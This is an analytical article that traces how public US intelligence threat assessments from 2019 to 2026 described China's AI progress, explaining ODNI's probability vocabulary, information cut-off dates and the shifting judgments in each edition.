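# What public intelligence threat assessments have said about foreign AI progress since 2019

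## What are these threat assessments, and how should they be read?

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is a public report in which US intelligence agencies tell Congress what they think most threatens the country. Most of it covers terrorism, drug trafficking, nuclear weapons and the plans of rival states. AI in other countries, above all China, is one of its smaller subjects. The 2019 edition was called the Worldwide Threat Assessment. British and other allied services publish their own reports. The passages on AI are short (the AI section of the 2026 edition runs to about a page), so one word or date can greatly affect their meaning, and it helps to know the conventions first.

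### Who writes the report, and who gets it

Together, the agencies are called the intelligence community, or IC. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them, and the director's office, ODNI, publishes the report. In her testimony on the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Tulsi Gabbard (2025) told senators that the report represents the collective view of 18 intelligence elements and draws on intelligence collection, open-source and private-sector information, and analysts' expertise.

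The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body inside ODNI, drafts the assessment. Its members, the National Intelligence Officers, work with analysts across the agencies. For the 2025 edition the council also consulted "foreign and external partners and experts", according to the foreword of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* for 2026 mentions only the IC and the wider US government in the matching sentence. The change may be only editorial, but less outside consultation would matter for AI because much of the expertise is outside government.

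Many agencies share the text of a threat assessment, and the report can show where they disagree. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* for 2024 reports that the NIC and four agencies favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and another agency could not decide. The AI sections of the 2025 and 2026 assessments record no such split. The agencies may have agreed about Chinese AI, or they may have disagreed but not thought it worth including, and the public text doesn't show which.

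Congress made the report compulsory in December 2020, after a year without a public edition. The requirement is in Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which is now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Annual reports on worldwide threats*. It requires the director to submit an assessment to the House and Senate intelligence and Armed Services committees by the first Monday of February each year. If the committees ask, the director and other agency heads must testify about it in open session.

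The same law requires the report to be unclassified. It allows a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods. Officials can discuss anything they withhold from the open hearing for that reason in a closed hearing immediately afterwards. The IC's web page about the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes the report as an unclassified summary of the IC's evaluation. The forewords say the NIC is ready to give policymakers more "in a classified setting".

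An omission from the ATA is weak evidence that the analysts were unaware of something. If an edition leaves out a well-known Chinese model, they may have missed it, covered it elsewhere, or thought it posed no threat. Critics find the public text thin on AI, and one possible reason is that the fuller account is secret. That does not excuse errors in the public statements, which ODNI chose to publish and anyone can check against events.

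These assessments are also tilted towards danger, because their purpose is to describe threats. In the foreword to the 2021 edition, the first under the new law, ODNI (2021) warned that the report "notably excludes assessments of US adversaries' vulnerabilities". The forewords from 2023 onwards omit that warning, and recent editions do discuss some Chinese weaknesses, including in chipmaking. Even so, the assessments are not meant to give a balanced account of how Chinese AI is doing, failures included.

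### The horizon and the cut-off

Each recent edition opens by stating that it concentrates on the most direct and serious threats "during the next year", a phrase that editions from 2024 onwards soften with "primarily". Some judgments extend well beyond that. The 2025 edition includes a projection about chip capacity through 2028 and a judgment about Chinese ambitions for 2030. The one-year horizon determines which threats are included but doesn't limit the period that judgments about them can cover.

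The introduction also gives an information cut-off, the last date of the information that analysts used. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* for 2023 has a cut-off of 18 January. Set beside ODNI's release notices for 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the date of Gabbard's testimony for 2025, the cut-offs line up like this:

| Edition | Information cut-off | Released or presented | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
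| 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | 49 |
| 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 49 |
| 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 7 |
| 2026 | 14 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 4 |

The 2023 and 2024 editions are dated 6 February and 5 February, the legal deadlines for those years, but were published a month later. In 2025 and 2026, analysts were still taking in information well after the deadline, and the text was published soon after they stopped.

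The weeks between an edition's information cut-off and its publication matter for AI. A Chinese model released in February 2024 could not have been included in the 2024 edition, even though it was no longer new when that edition appeared. The cut-offs are also unevenly spaced, with almost fourteen months between those for the 2024 and 2025 editions and twelve between the previous pair. By early December 2026, the information in the newest edition was nearly nine months old.

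### A few AI terms

ODNI uses some technical terms without explaining them, and readers need a few more to compare its judgments with events. *Generative AI* means models that create content such as text, images, video or audio. A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Chatbots run on LLMs. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2024 may look ordinary two years later.

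An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. This matters for checking intelligence judgments because outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model as soon as it appears. They can test a model kept on a company's own servers only in the ways the company allows, and they usually can't test a military model at all. The technology section of the 2025 edition and the AI section of the 2026 edition don't use the terms "frontier model" or "open-weight model". They use the looser term "models".

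*Advanced chips* are the most capable processors, including those that train and run large AI models. Manufacturers name chip generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. ODNI treats 7 nm chips as advanced and calls chips of 28 nm and above "legacy" chips, which are used in cars and household appliances. Manufacturers normally make the newest chips with EUV lithography, which prints circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China. A country can therefore make a very large number of chips and still be short of the ones that matter most for AI.

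### What "probably" means

US analysts do not choose their probability words freely. An internal rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties each one to a range. It is public, as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), and offers two parallel sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
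| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one set and requires a disclaimer when they mix the two. The ATA mixes them freely. For example, the 2025 paragraph on Chinese AI uses "almost certainly" from the first set and "probably" from the second. The introductions and forewords of recent editions don't include a key, so readers have to consult the table separately.

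Under these ranges, if analysts correctly use "probably" in ten separate judgments, two to four or five of them should turn out false, so one miss doesn't show that the analysts made a mistake. Judgments made with "almost certainly" should be false only one to five times in a hundred, so a single miss is meaningful evidence that the odds were wrong, but not proof. Each edition contains too few AI judgments with these words for a proper statistical test.

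Analysts may not follow the table strictly. A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, recalled that "a tiny percentage" of thousands of assessments used the framework, and called it restrictive and cumbersome. That is one person's experience, and it includes quick emails and phone calls, for which analysts don't consult a seven-point scale. They have more time to choose their words in a yearly report that many agencies review. Still, it seems wise to treat the boundaries between the bands as approximate.

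Many sentences, including every sentence in the AI section of the 2026 edition, contain no word from the table. Some statements in that section are unqualified ("China is the most capable competitor in the AI space"), and others use phrases such as "has the potential to", which claim very little. The directive gives no probability range for "could" or "may". The 2023 edition states that China's AI and data-analysis capabilities "could expand beyond domestic use", which would be correct whether or not they expanded.

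### Confidence is something else

Probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence reflects how much source material supports the judgment, how good that material is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who has barely glimpsed the coin might give the same 50 percent with low confidence. To keep the two concepts distinct, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

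Likelihood and confidence can't be fully separated. A 2019 paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence officers, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but it would make no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because nobody can reach a likelihood of 95 percent on poor evidence. The paper, which ODNI released in 2024, also found that agencies disagreed about what earns a "high" or "moderate" rating, that "moderate" seemed to be the default for most products, and that senior readers found the system confusing.

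The AI sections of the 2025 and 2026 assessments state no confidence levels, so readers can't tell how well supported a judgment is. A claim that something is "probably" true might rest on intercepted planning documents or on a few articles in Chinese military journals.

### Four kinds of statement

*Words of Estimative Probability*, the 1964 essay by CIA analyst Sherman Kent that lies behind the modern probability words, opens with a briefing officer making three statements at a map. The first is that there is a new airfield here with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that its owners could easily lengthen the runways and work the field into their system of strategic bases, and it is possible that they will. The statements sound alike in a briefing, but the first describes something seen, the second is an inference, and the third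 is about the future. Statements about foreign AI can be sorted in a similar way, except that inferences about what a government wants also need to be separated from inferences about what it can do.

A description of the present reports the situation at the cut-off date. For example, ODNI wrote in the 2025 edition that "China is experiencing a boom in generative AI". Events in 2026 can't make that false. Only better information about early 2025 could, such as a count showing that few new Chinese models had appeared, and even then people could argue about what counts as a "boom". In the same section, ODNI put China's share of world capacity for legacy logic chips at 39.3 percent, which is easier to disprove because an industry census could contradict it.

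A judgment of intent concerns what a government wants or plans. The 2026 edition, for example, says China aims "to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Whether China leads in 2030 would not test this judgment, because China could sincerely try and fail. Evidence against it would be authoritative planning documents that set a different goal, or several years in which Beijing severely underfunded the effort despite having the money.

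A capability judgment is about what a country can do, whether or not it ever does it. ODNI wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that "Chinese AI firms are already world leaders in voice and image recognition". Comparative tests from those years could refute this if they showed Chinese systems well behind. When agencies underestimate a country, the error becomes clear once the country produces something they had judged beyond it. One working demonstration is enough to establish a capability, but the lack of one proves little, especially if the country has reason to hide what it can do.

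A forecast is the only one of the four that later events can refute directly. In its 2024 edition, ODNI forecast that China would make 40 percent of all 28-nm legacy chips "by 2025", based on the number of factories about to open. Because this forecast gives a quantity and a date, it can be checked against production counts. The same paragraph makes a much vaguer forecast that China "will face challenges" in making high-quality, cutting-edge chips in high volume without EUV machines. Since any chipmaker faces challenges and the forecast gives no figure for quality or volume, it is hard to think of a factory output, short of effortless success, that would prove it wrong.

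The directive sets a higher standard than this. Analysts should address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome", partly so that others can check their accuracy later, and should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

A probability word may apply to only part of a sentence. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" for taking over from the United States, by 2030, as the country with the most influence in AI. "Almost certainly" means a probability of 95 percent or more, and here it applies to the existence of the strategy, not its chances of success. A hurried reader can easily miss this and conclude that US intelligence expects China to win. A few lines later, ODNI wrote that the Chinese armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) "probably" plan to use LLMs for deception and fake news. This likewise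 means a 55 to 80 percent chance that a plan exists, and ODNI gave no odds that the PLA will carry it out.

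## What did US assessments say about China's AI from 2019 to 2023?

The 2030 date that ODNI attached to China's AI ambitions comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. The plan called for China to draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, to make major breakthroughs and lead the world in some parts of the field by 2025, and to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target size for the core AI industry at each date, rising to a trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion at the time, by 2030.

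When US agencies wrote their January 2019 assessment, China had already published a timetable for AI, and its first deadline was less than two years away. The four assessments the agencies gave Congress between 2019 and 2023 contain very little about how far China had progressed, and most of their material on AI is outside the passages on China.

| Edition | Information cut-off | Released | AI in the passages on China |
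|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 January 2019 | 29 January 2019 | Facial recognition, without the term "AI" |
| 2020 | No public edition | – | – |
| 2021 | 9 April 2021 | 13 April 2021 | None in the China chapter; one list in the technology section |
| 2022 | 21 January 2022 | 8 March 2022 | None |
| 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | One sentence |

### 2019: a race with no runners named

Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, presented ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) to the Senate intelligence committee. Its section on emerging technologies has separate headings for AI, communications, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing. The text under the AI heading is three sentences long.

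In the first sentence, ODNI defined AI as "systems that imitate aspects of human cognition" and judged that a "global race" to develop it would probably speed up the arrival of highly capable, "application-specific" systems that matter for national security. An application-specific system is built for a single job, such as recognising faces or steering a drone. In the second, ODNI said that as universities, companies and governments deploy more AI, people are likely to trust it to make more decisions, which would lead to economic, military, ethical and privacy problems. In the third, it warned that interactions between several advanced AI systems could produce unexpected results, including "battlefield surprise".

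These sentences don't identify who was in the race or who was ahead, but readers took them to be about China. CSET (2019), a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, quoted the passage at the start of a piece on China's access to foreign AI technology, though it would have suited a piece on Russia or Israel equally well.

ODNI used "likely" in the first sentence, but a probability word doesn't make a judgment testable. The claim is that a race makes AI develop faster than it otherwise would, and nobody can observe how fast AI would develop without the race.

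The phrase "application-specific" fit most of the AI in use in January 2019, which did one job, and ODNI did not rule out broader systems. But the biggest change in the field over the next four years came from general-purpose language models. A member of Congress relying on this passage would have expected better face recognition and targeting software, not a chatbot that could also write code.

ODNI was more definite about the overall direction. The introduction to its technology section said that the innovations behind military and economic strength "will increasingly originate outside the United States" as the US lead in science and technology shrinks. ODNI also expected foreign actors to try harder to acquire talent, companies, data and intellectual property, legally or otherwise. It gave Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as its two examples of leaders who see home-grown science and technology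 as key to sovereignty, economic prospects and national power. This was a judgment about the two men's beliefs, and it didn't indicate that China's AI industry was far larger than Russia's. ODNI also gave no figure for the US lead, so readers can't tell how much it expected the lead to shrink.

The 2019 edition's most concrete statement about Chinese AI is outside the AI section and doesn't use the term "AI". In the passage on Xi's tightening control over Chinese society, ODNI wrote that the government was using facial recognition, which is a form of AI, along with biometrics and vehicle GPS tracking to strengthen its monitoring of the population. The most testable forecast is also outside the AI section. ODNI judged that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" (realistic fake images, audio and video made with machine learning) in influence campaigns against the United States,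 but it did not specify which adversaries.

### The missing year

No public assessment appeared in 2020, for a reason unrelated to AI. Coats's 2019 testimony had contradicted President Trump. According to Responsible Statecraft (2020), an online foreign policy magazine, Trump complained publicly about the agencies' judgments that Iran was still complying with its nuclear agreement and that North Korea would not disarm soon.

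In January 2020 ODNI officials informally asked the House and Senate intelligence committees not to hold public hearings that year, according to a single source familiar with the talks cited in CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020). The source added that the officials had not formally refused to testify. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, had asked for a hearing on 12 February. The week before, an ODNI spokesperson called the talks about timing "productive" in CBS News' *House intel briefing on worldwide threat assessment delayed*, but the hearing did not take place on that date. On 9 March TIME (2020) reported that a draft existed. Two senior officials who had reviewed it said it warned that the United States remained unprepared for a global pandemic. At the end of July, Responsible Statecraft still described a standstill.

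The best explanation for the postponement is that the agencies did not want to contradict the president in public again, though they never confirmed it. ODNI declined to comment to TIME, which described the postponement as unexplained. The pandemic can't have been the original reason, since the request to avoid public hearings dates from mid-January, before COVID-19 became a crisis in the United States. The break was unusual, because one or both committees had heard open threat testimony every year for a quarter of a century, as Patja, Priess and colleagues (2020) pointed out that February in *Clapper, Hayden, and McCabe on the Worldwide Threat Briefing*.

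The lack of a 2020 edition probably matters less for AI than it seems to. In the almost 27 months between the 2019 and 2021 cut-offs, OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that convinced many researchers of the value of larger models, and the first deadline in China's plan passed. An edition published in February 2020 would have come too early to cover either event, and might have included only a few sentences on AI, like those of 2019. But it could have shown whether the agencies' attention was already moving towards China as a technology rival, as it clearly had by the 2021 edition.

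### 2021: China as the "primary strategic competitor"

Avril Haines, the new director, released ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021) in April. China now came first, in its own chapter. An article on the defence news site Overt Defense, *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021), called this a stark departure from 2019, when "China and Russia" shared about two-thirds of a page. That comparison overstates the change, because the 2019 edition also had a couple of pages on China under East Asia.

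The report's China chapter never mentions AI, although ODNI wrote in the foreword that the report dealt with technology "primarily in the sections on threat actors, such as China and Russia". The chapter's technology coverage is a short paragraph calling China "the top threat to US technological competitiveness" because the Communist Party targets the technology of US and allied companies and research institutions, with methods ranging from public investment to theft. The paragraph is about China acquiring other people's technology and has little on what Chinese engineers could build themselves.

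AI appears thirteen pages later, in a half-page section on emerging technology. The section opens with the judgment that US leadership in these technologies "is increasingly challenged, primarily by China". ODNI expected that, with "a more level playing field", new developments would come from more countries "and with less warning".

The first half of this statement continues the 2019 theme of a shrinking US lead and names China as the main challenger. The second half is new and more interesting, because intelligence agencies exist largely to give warning, and they told Congress that they expected to give less of it. No one can test that claim, since ODNI did not define a surprise or count past ones. It is still useful for legislators to know, perhaps more useful than a confident ranking would have been. It may be the best sentence bearing on AI in any of the four editions, though it is about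 all emerging technology and covers AI only by implication.

ODNI wrote that China had a goal of leading in "various emerging technology fields" by 2030, but it did not list the fields or cite a Chinese document. AI was surely one of them, since China's 2017 AI plan has the same date. But the sentence is not specifically about AI, because a broader innovation strategy that Beijing published in 2016 also has that date. ODNI's judgment of intent is safe because the Chinese government had announced the goal itself.

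ODNI went on to call China "the primary strategic competitor" because, it said, China had "a well-resourced and comprehensive strategy to acquire and use technology". It cited as parts of that strategy Military-Civil Fusion, a policy of passing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law, which by ODNI's account requires all Chinese entities to share technology and information with the military and the security services. This evidence concerns money, planning and legal powers, and a country could have all three and still produce mediocre AI. The argument would have been much stronger had ODNI included any results, such as how Chinese systems compared with American ones at some task.

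ODNI listed AI alongside biotechnology and advanced computing as "broad enabling technologies" that Beijing considered critical to its military and economic future. An earlier list of technologies that "warrant extra attention" also includes AI, but does not link the technologies to any country.

The section is more informative about AI in Russia than in China, even though China had the far bigger AI programme. ODNI wrote that a lack of resources had forced Moscow to concentrate its own research on a few key technologies, "such as military applications of AI". This shows what Russia wanted AI for, how high a priority it was, and what was holding the work back, none of which the same page covers for China.

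### 2022: AI and China come apart

ODNI's *2022 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) says less about Chinese AI than the 2021 edition did. Its China chapter, about four pages long, again never mentions AI. The technology section, now titled "Innovative Use of New Technology", no longer mentions China. The 2030 goal, the phrase "primary strategic competitor" and the judgment about US leadership are gone.

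That section mentions AI twice. The first mention is in a list of fields, with biotechnology, robotics and new materials, in which ODNI saw the line between commercial and military work blurring. In the second, ODNI described efforts to put AI to military use as "nascent" and judged that they "probably will remain within the purview of great powers and wealthier states". It grouped military AI with hypersonic weapons and contrasted both with drones and cyber tools, which are cheap enough for small states and armed groups. ODNI gave Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, which had recently used drones in war, as examples.

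This forecast includes a probability word and is testable, since a poor country or a militia fielding military AI would count against it. However, ODNI set no date and did not define "military AI", so a drone that recognises its target on its own might or might not qualify.

ODNI did not explain why China had disappeared from the technology section. The most likely explanation is that that year's drafters organised the section by how people use weapons and tools, rather than by country as in the previous year, and Chinese AI fitted neither that scheme nor a China chapter already full of material on missiles, Taiwan and espionage. The war in Ukraine can't be the reason, because the analysts stopped taking in information a month before Russia invaded. *Lessons from The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the written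 text still gave China the most prominence, while the hearings in March were largely about Ukraine. The agencies were also still worried about Chinese technology. The China chapter repeats the "top threat" line, and ODNI added that espionage, subsidies and trade policy were helping Beijing towards leadership of the world's "technological advancement and standards".

A small edit to the foreword supports this. In 2021, the sentence about what the country chapters cover included the phrase "weapons of mass destruction and technology". The 2022 edition replaced "technology" with "cyber", which is more accurate.

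Other parts of the US government did compare countries in public. Two months after the cut-off for the 2022 edition, the Congressional Research Service published *Emerging Military Technologies* (2022), a survey of six technologies that lists AI first. It describes the United States as the leader in many of them, with China and Russia "making steady progress". That statement is broad and doesn't specify which technologies the United States leads, but it gave members of Congress a rough ranking of the countries, which the intelligence agencies' text for that year did not provide.

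### 2023: one sentence at the end of the chapter

The China chapter of the 2023 edition has a long new section called "Technology and Economics". It covers chip factories, critical minerals, batteries, solar panels, drug ingredients and the ways China obtains foreign know-how, but it does not mention AI.

The chapter discusses AI in its last bullet point, under "Malign Influence Operations", after material about pressure on US politicians and the monitoring of Chinese students abroad. ODNI wrote there that China was "rapidly expanding and improving" its capabilities in AI and big data analytics (software that finds patterns in very large collections of records), "which could expand beyond domestic use".

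The word "could" commits ODNI to nothing, but the first half of the sentence is the first direct statement in these editions that China's AI was improving, rather than that Beijing wanted it to. ODNI describes the improvement as rapid but doesn't state how advanced China's AI was. A country can improve rapidly from far behind or from just behind, and readers need to know which in order to judge how worried to be.

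The sentence does not explain "domestic use", but the same chapter describes China as the world leader in "applying surveillance and censorship", so ODNI probably meant AI for monitoring and influencing people. A reader would think of Chinese AI as a propaganda and surveillance tool that might spread abroad. The sentence does not mention that China might compete with the United States in AI as an industry, or as a general source of military and economic power, even though that was the main focus of the Chinese plan.

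AI is more prominent in the 2023 technology section. ODNI opened it by warning that new technologies, "particularly in the fields of AI and biotechnology", are spreading faster than companies and governments can shape norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. It expected technologies to combine into breakthroughs that specialists in any one field would not foresee. One such combination was high-performance computing, big data and machine learning, with "broad yet unidentified consequences" for defence, the economy and political stability. ODNI also said adversaries were collecting data, from Americans' personal details to government records, to make their spying, influence campaigns and attacks more effective. It named China in this section for its genetic databases and supercomputers, but its warning about AI applied to the whole world.

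The information cut-off for this edition came seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chapters on individual countries, technology and other transnational threats do not mention language models, chatbots or generative AI. The only later chapter is about wars and fragile states.

The seven weeks between ChatGPT's release and the 2023 edition's cut-off only partly excuse the omission of language models. That is little time for a text that many agencies have to agree on, and few people in January 2023 knew how much ChatGPT would matter. But Chinese laboratories were already building language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a very large one, Wu Dao 2.0, in June 2021, before the cut-offs of both the 2022 and 2023 editions. A better defence is that the report covers threats in the coming year, and a Chinese language model of 2021 did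 not threaten anyone. On that view the omission was reasonable at the time, but it left Congress without a public baseline from its intelligence agencies when Chinese models did begin to matter.

### Chinese AI or Chinese ambition?

These editions assessed technology in general and Chinese ambition much more than Chinese AI. In the passages on China and on technology, ODNI did not name any Chinese AI company, laboratory or system, or compare Chinese AI with American AI. Those passages contain statements of intent (the 2030 goal), a few forecasts about AI worldwide, and two descriptions of the present (facial recognition in 2019 and rapid improvement in 2023), but no judgment of capability.

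The closest these assessments came to ranking China's AI was a claim about surveillance. ODNI wrote in 2021, and repeated in both later editions, that China "leads the world in applying surveillance systems and censorship". The word "applying" makes this a claim about how much the Chinese state used these tools, which could be true even if its cameras and software were no better than anyone else's.

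These short public assessments made more specific forecasts about China's space program than about its AI, even though the same agencies covered both in the same chapters under the same secrecy rules. In 2021 ODNI expected China's space station to be operational between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 it reported that the station had reached full operational capability in 2022, so the public could see that the forecast was correct. ODNI also judged in 2023 that China "probably will achieve world-class status" in nearly every area of space technology by 2030. That judgment includes a date, a probability and a standard of performance, although "world-class" is a little loose. The assessments made no equivalent judgment about AI, even though Beijing had published its own 2030 target for it.

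Part of the difference is that space hardware is easier to watch. US intelligence has tracked launches and photographed space stations for decades, while an AI model is a file on a server. The agencies may also have described Chinese AI more fully in classified reports. But Chinese AI researchers were publishing a great deal in those years, often in English, so the agencies could have made a rough public comparison without secret sources. More probably, the people who decided what went into the report did not yet think of Chinese AI as a threat in its own right. The clearest sign of this is the 2021 edition, the first after the 2020 deadline in China's plan. In it, ODNI told Congress about China's goal for 2030 but did not mention whether China had met its goal for 2020.

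## How did the US judgment change from 2024 to 2026?

In its 2024 assessment, ODNI told Congress that Chinese AI companies were "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technologies. Earlier editions had covered what Beijing wanted from AI, and this was the first judgment since 2019 of how good Chinese AI was. ODNI repeated the sentence in 2025 and dropped it in 2026. Changes like this one may not reflect a new judgment, because ODNI also reorganised the whole report twice in those years and may have cut some sentences only because they didn't fit the new layout.

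### 2024: the "industrial age"

The 2024 edition, completed almost fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT, has much more on AI than the 2023 edition. The China chapter, which had a single sentence on AI in 2023, now covers it under four headings: technology, the military, influence operations and intelligence operations. The general discussion of AI is about twenty pages later, in a section called "Disruptive Technology".

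In its 2024 threat assessment, ODNI wrote that new machine learning models "are moving AI into its industrial age". It didn't define the phrase, which presumably means that AI was leaving the laboratory and companies were starting to build and sell it in bulk. That is a fair description of early 2024, but it is hard to think of an event that would contradict it. ODNI expected large economic effects "for both winners and followers", without naming any country as either, and listed dangers including deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

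This section presents generative AI mainly as a tool for scientists and engineers, and its one worked example is drug discovery. Developing a new drug takes more than ten years and billions of dollars on average, and models that predict how a compound will behave in the body can spare chemists a lot of work on compounds that would fail. ODNI added that Chinese researchers had called this use of generative AI "revolutionary". Their description shows enthusiasm, but it isn't evidence that Chinese laboratories had found any drugs this way or were better at it than American ones.

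The claim that Chinese companies were world leaders is in the same section but concerns an older kind of AI. Recognising a voice or a face and searching video for a person are single-purpose tasks that software could already do well when ChatGPT came out. ODNI did not rate Chinese companies on generative AI, but a reader who confused the two subjects could have concluded that China led in both.

Several companies from different countries can be "world leaders" at once, so even within its four fields, the claim allows that American firms may have been as good or better. Elsewhere in the same edition, ODNI repeated its older and stronger claim that China "leads the world" in applying surveillance and censorship. Unlike that claim, the new one is about the quality of the companies' products, which outsiders can test more easily.

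In 2024 ODNI made an important change to an older sentence about China's AI and data-analysis capabilities. In 2023 it had written that they "could expand beyond domestic use". In 2024 it wrote that China was improving them "for intelligence operations", and expected Chinese officials to try to use advanced analytics against political targets abroad. ODNI now described use abroad as a purpose rather than a possibility, but still gave no measure of how good the tools were.

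The 2024 edition also dropped the judgment that China would remain the top threat to US technological competitiveness, which had appeared in the previous three editions. *Intelligence Threat Assessment Released*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, begins its summary of the 2023 edition with that judgment. The 2024 technology section opens with China's wish to become "a world S&T superpower" (science and technology). The old judgment was mostly about China taking other people's technology. The 2024 section still includes theft as one of several methods, but it puts China's own ambitions first.

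### 2025: a boom with no names in it

ODNI organized the 2025 report by actor, starting with drug cartels and terrorists, and dropped the separate technology section. This also removed general remarks about AI, such as the one about its industrial age. Most of the remaining material on Chinese AI is in one paragraph of the China chapter.

Much of that paragraph repeats the previous year's. The sentence about world leaders is identical. The list of things China wants AI for is nearly the same, with smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare and intelligent weapons kept and "drug discovery" replaced by the broader "S&T innovation". A repeated sentence doesn't show whether analysts checked it again or just left it in. Almost fourteen months passed between the two cut-offs, which is a long time in AI, so the repeated "already" reads a little oddly.

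The new material on generative AI is a single clause, in which ODNI described a boom "with the rapid emergence of a large number of PRC-developed models" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China). This describes only how many models there were. It would fit a hundred mediocre models as well as five excellent ones and ninety-five imitators, though the second case would matter far more to the United States.

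The 2025 edition does not name DeepSeek or any other Chinese AI developer, although DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that drew worldwide attention, about two months before the cut-off. The sentence about the boom probably covers R1 without naming it.

Lack of time is a poor explanation, because the same edition describes killings in Syria in early March 2025, less than three weeks before the cut-off, so the analysts could add recent events. ODNI was also willing to name Chinese hardware. The China chapter identifies the aircraft carrier *Fujian*, the PCH191 rocket launcher and the DF-27 missile, and gives the missile's estimated range as 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. It has nothing as specific on AI, even though anyone could download R1 and test it.

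The language about China around the AI paragraph became sharper in 2025. In 2024 ODNI wrote that China sought to become a science and technology superpower. In 2025 it wrote that China was using "an aggressive, whole-of-government approach" to become one and to "surpass the United States". The 2024 edition also reported that an unnamed state-owned enterprise planned to invest at least $13.7 billion in several industries including AI, while the 2025 edition reported that the Chinese government was investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in priority technologies. These figures don't show that spending grew, because the first is one company's plan and the second is a whole government's spending, and neither separates AI from chips or biotechnology.

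ODNI also put a bullet point about theft directly under the AI paragraph. It states that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property to "leapfrog over technological hurdles", and that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases "as of 2021". The 80 percent figure was about four years old and covered every industry. ODNI did not say that Chinese AI owes a lot to stolen work, though the bullet point's placement suggests it. This may be true, but nothing in the bullet point supports it.

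### 2026: a chapter for technology

The 2026 edition has a chapter called "Technological Challenges", ODNI's first on the subject in these years. It covers AI and then quantum computing, and it comes second, after the chapter on threats to the US homeland and before the sections on military, space and cyber threats. AI had moved from a paragraph in the China chapter to its own heading near the front, which is good evidence that ODNI thought it more important than before.

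It is weaker evidence that ODNI had more to tell Congress about China, because most of the AI section concerns the technology in general and only the last two sentences cover China's own AI. ODNI said AI lets machines simulate human "learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity, and autonomy", a much broader definition than the 2019 one, which mentioned only "aspects of human cognition". It also described what generative AI produces, how armies and intelligence analysts use AI, and why advanced chips matter.

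ODNI also wrote in this section that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that the risks of AI autonomy need "careful human engineering" before anyone deploys such systems widely. These are recommendations, which intelligence analysts normally leave to policymakers and which later events can't prove right or wrong. They show that by March 2026 the agencies were prepared to tell Congress that AI could be dangerous regardless of who built it. The closest statement in earlier editions is the 2019 warning that several advanced systems might interact in unexpected ways.

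In 2024 and 2025, ODNI discussed Chinese chipmaking close to Chinese AI but didn't connect the two, and it mentioned China's best chips only as parts for phones and cryptocurrency mining. In 2026 it belatedly made the connection, which is basic to any estimate of where Chinese AI might go. It wrote that advanced chips "underpin the most advanced AI R&D" because they let developers train the largest models on massive datasets.

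In 2026 ODNI called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". At the time of the 2025 edition, Tulsi Gabbard had called China the "most capable strategic competitor" of the United States, according to Pardafas' *U.S. Intelligence Report Labels China as Top Military and Cyber Threat*, but she was talking about missiles, aircraft, nuclear weapons and hacking. The 2026 statement is the first in these assessments to rank China in AI specifically. It places China second, which few people would have disputed, and would be equally true whether China was a month or five years behind the United States.

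ODNI wrote that China "is driving AI adoption at scale", at home and abroad, and credited its large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing partnerships with other countries. Adoption means getting people and businesses to use AI, which is different from inventing better AI. In the same paragraph, ODNI used the word "innovation" to describe the US position. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the US is ahead in making the technology and China is good at spreading it, though ODNI did not draw that comparison or claim that China was ahead in adoption.

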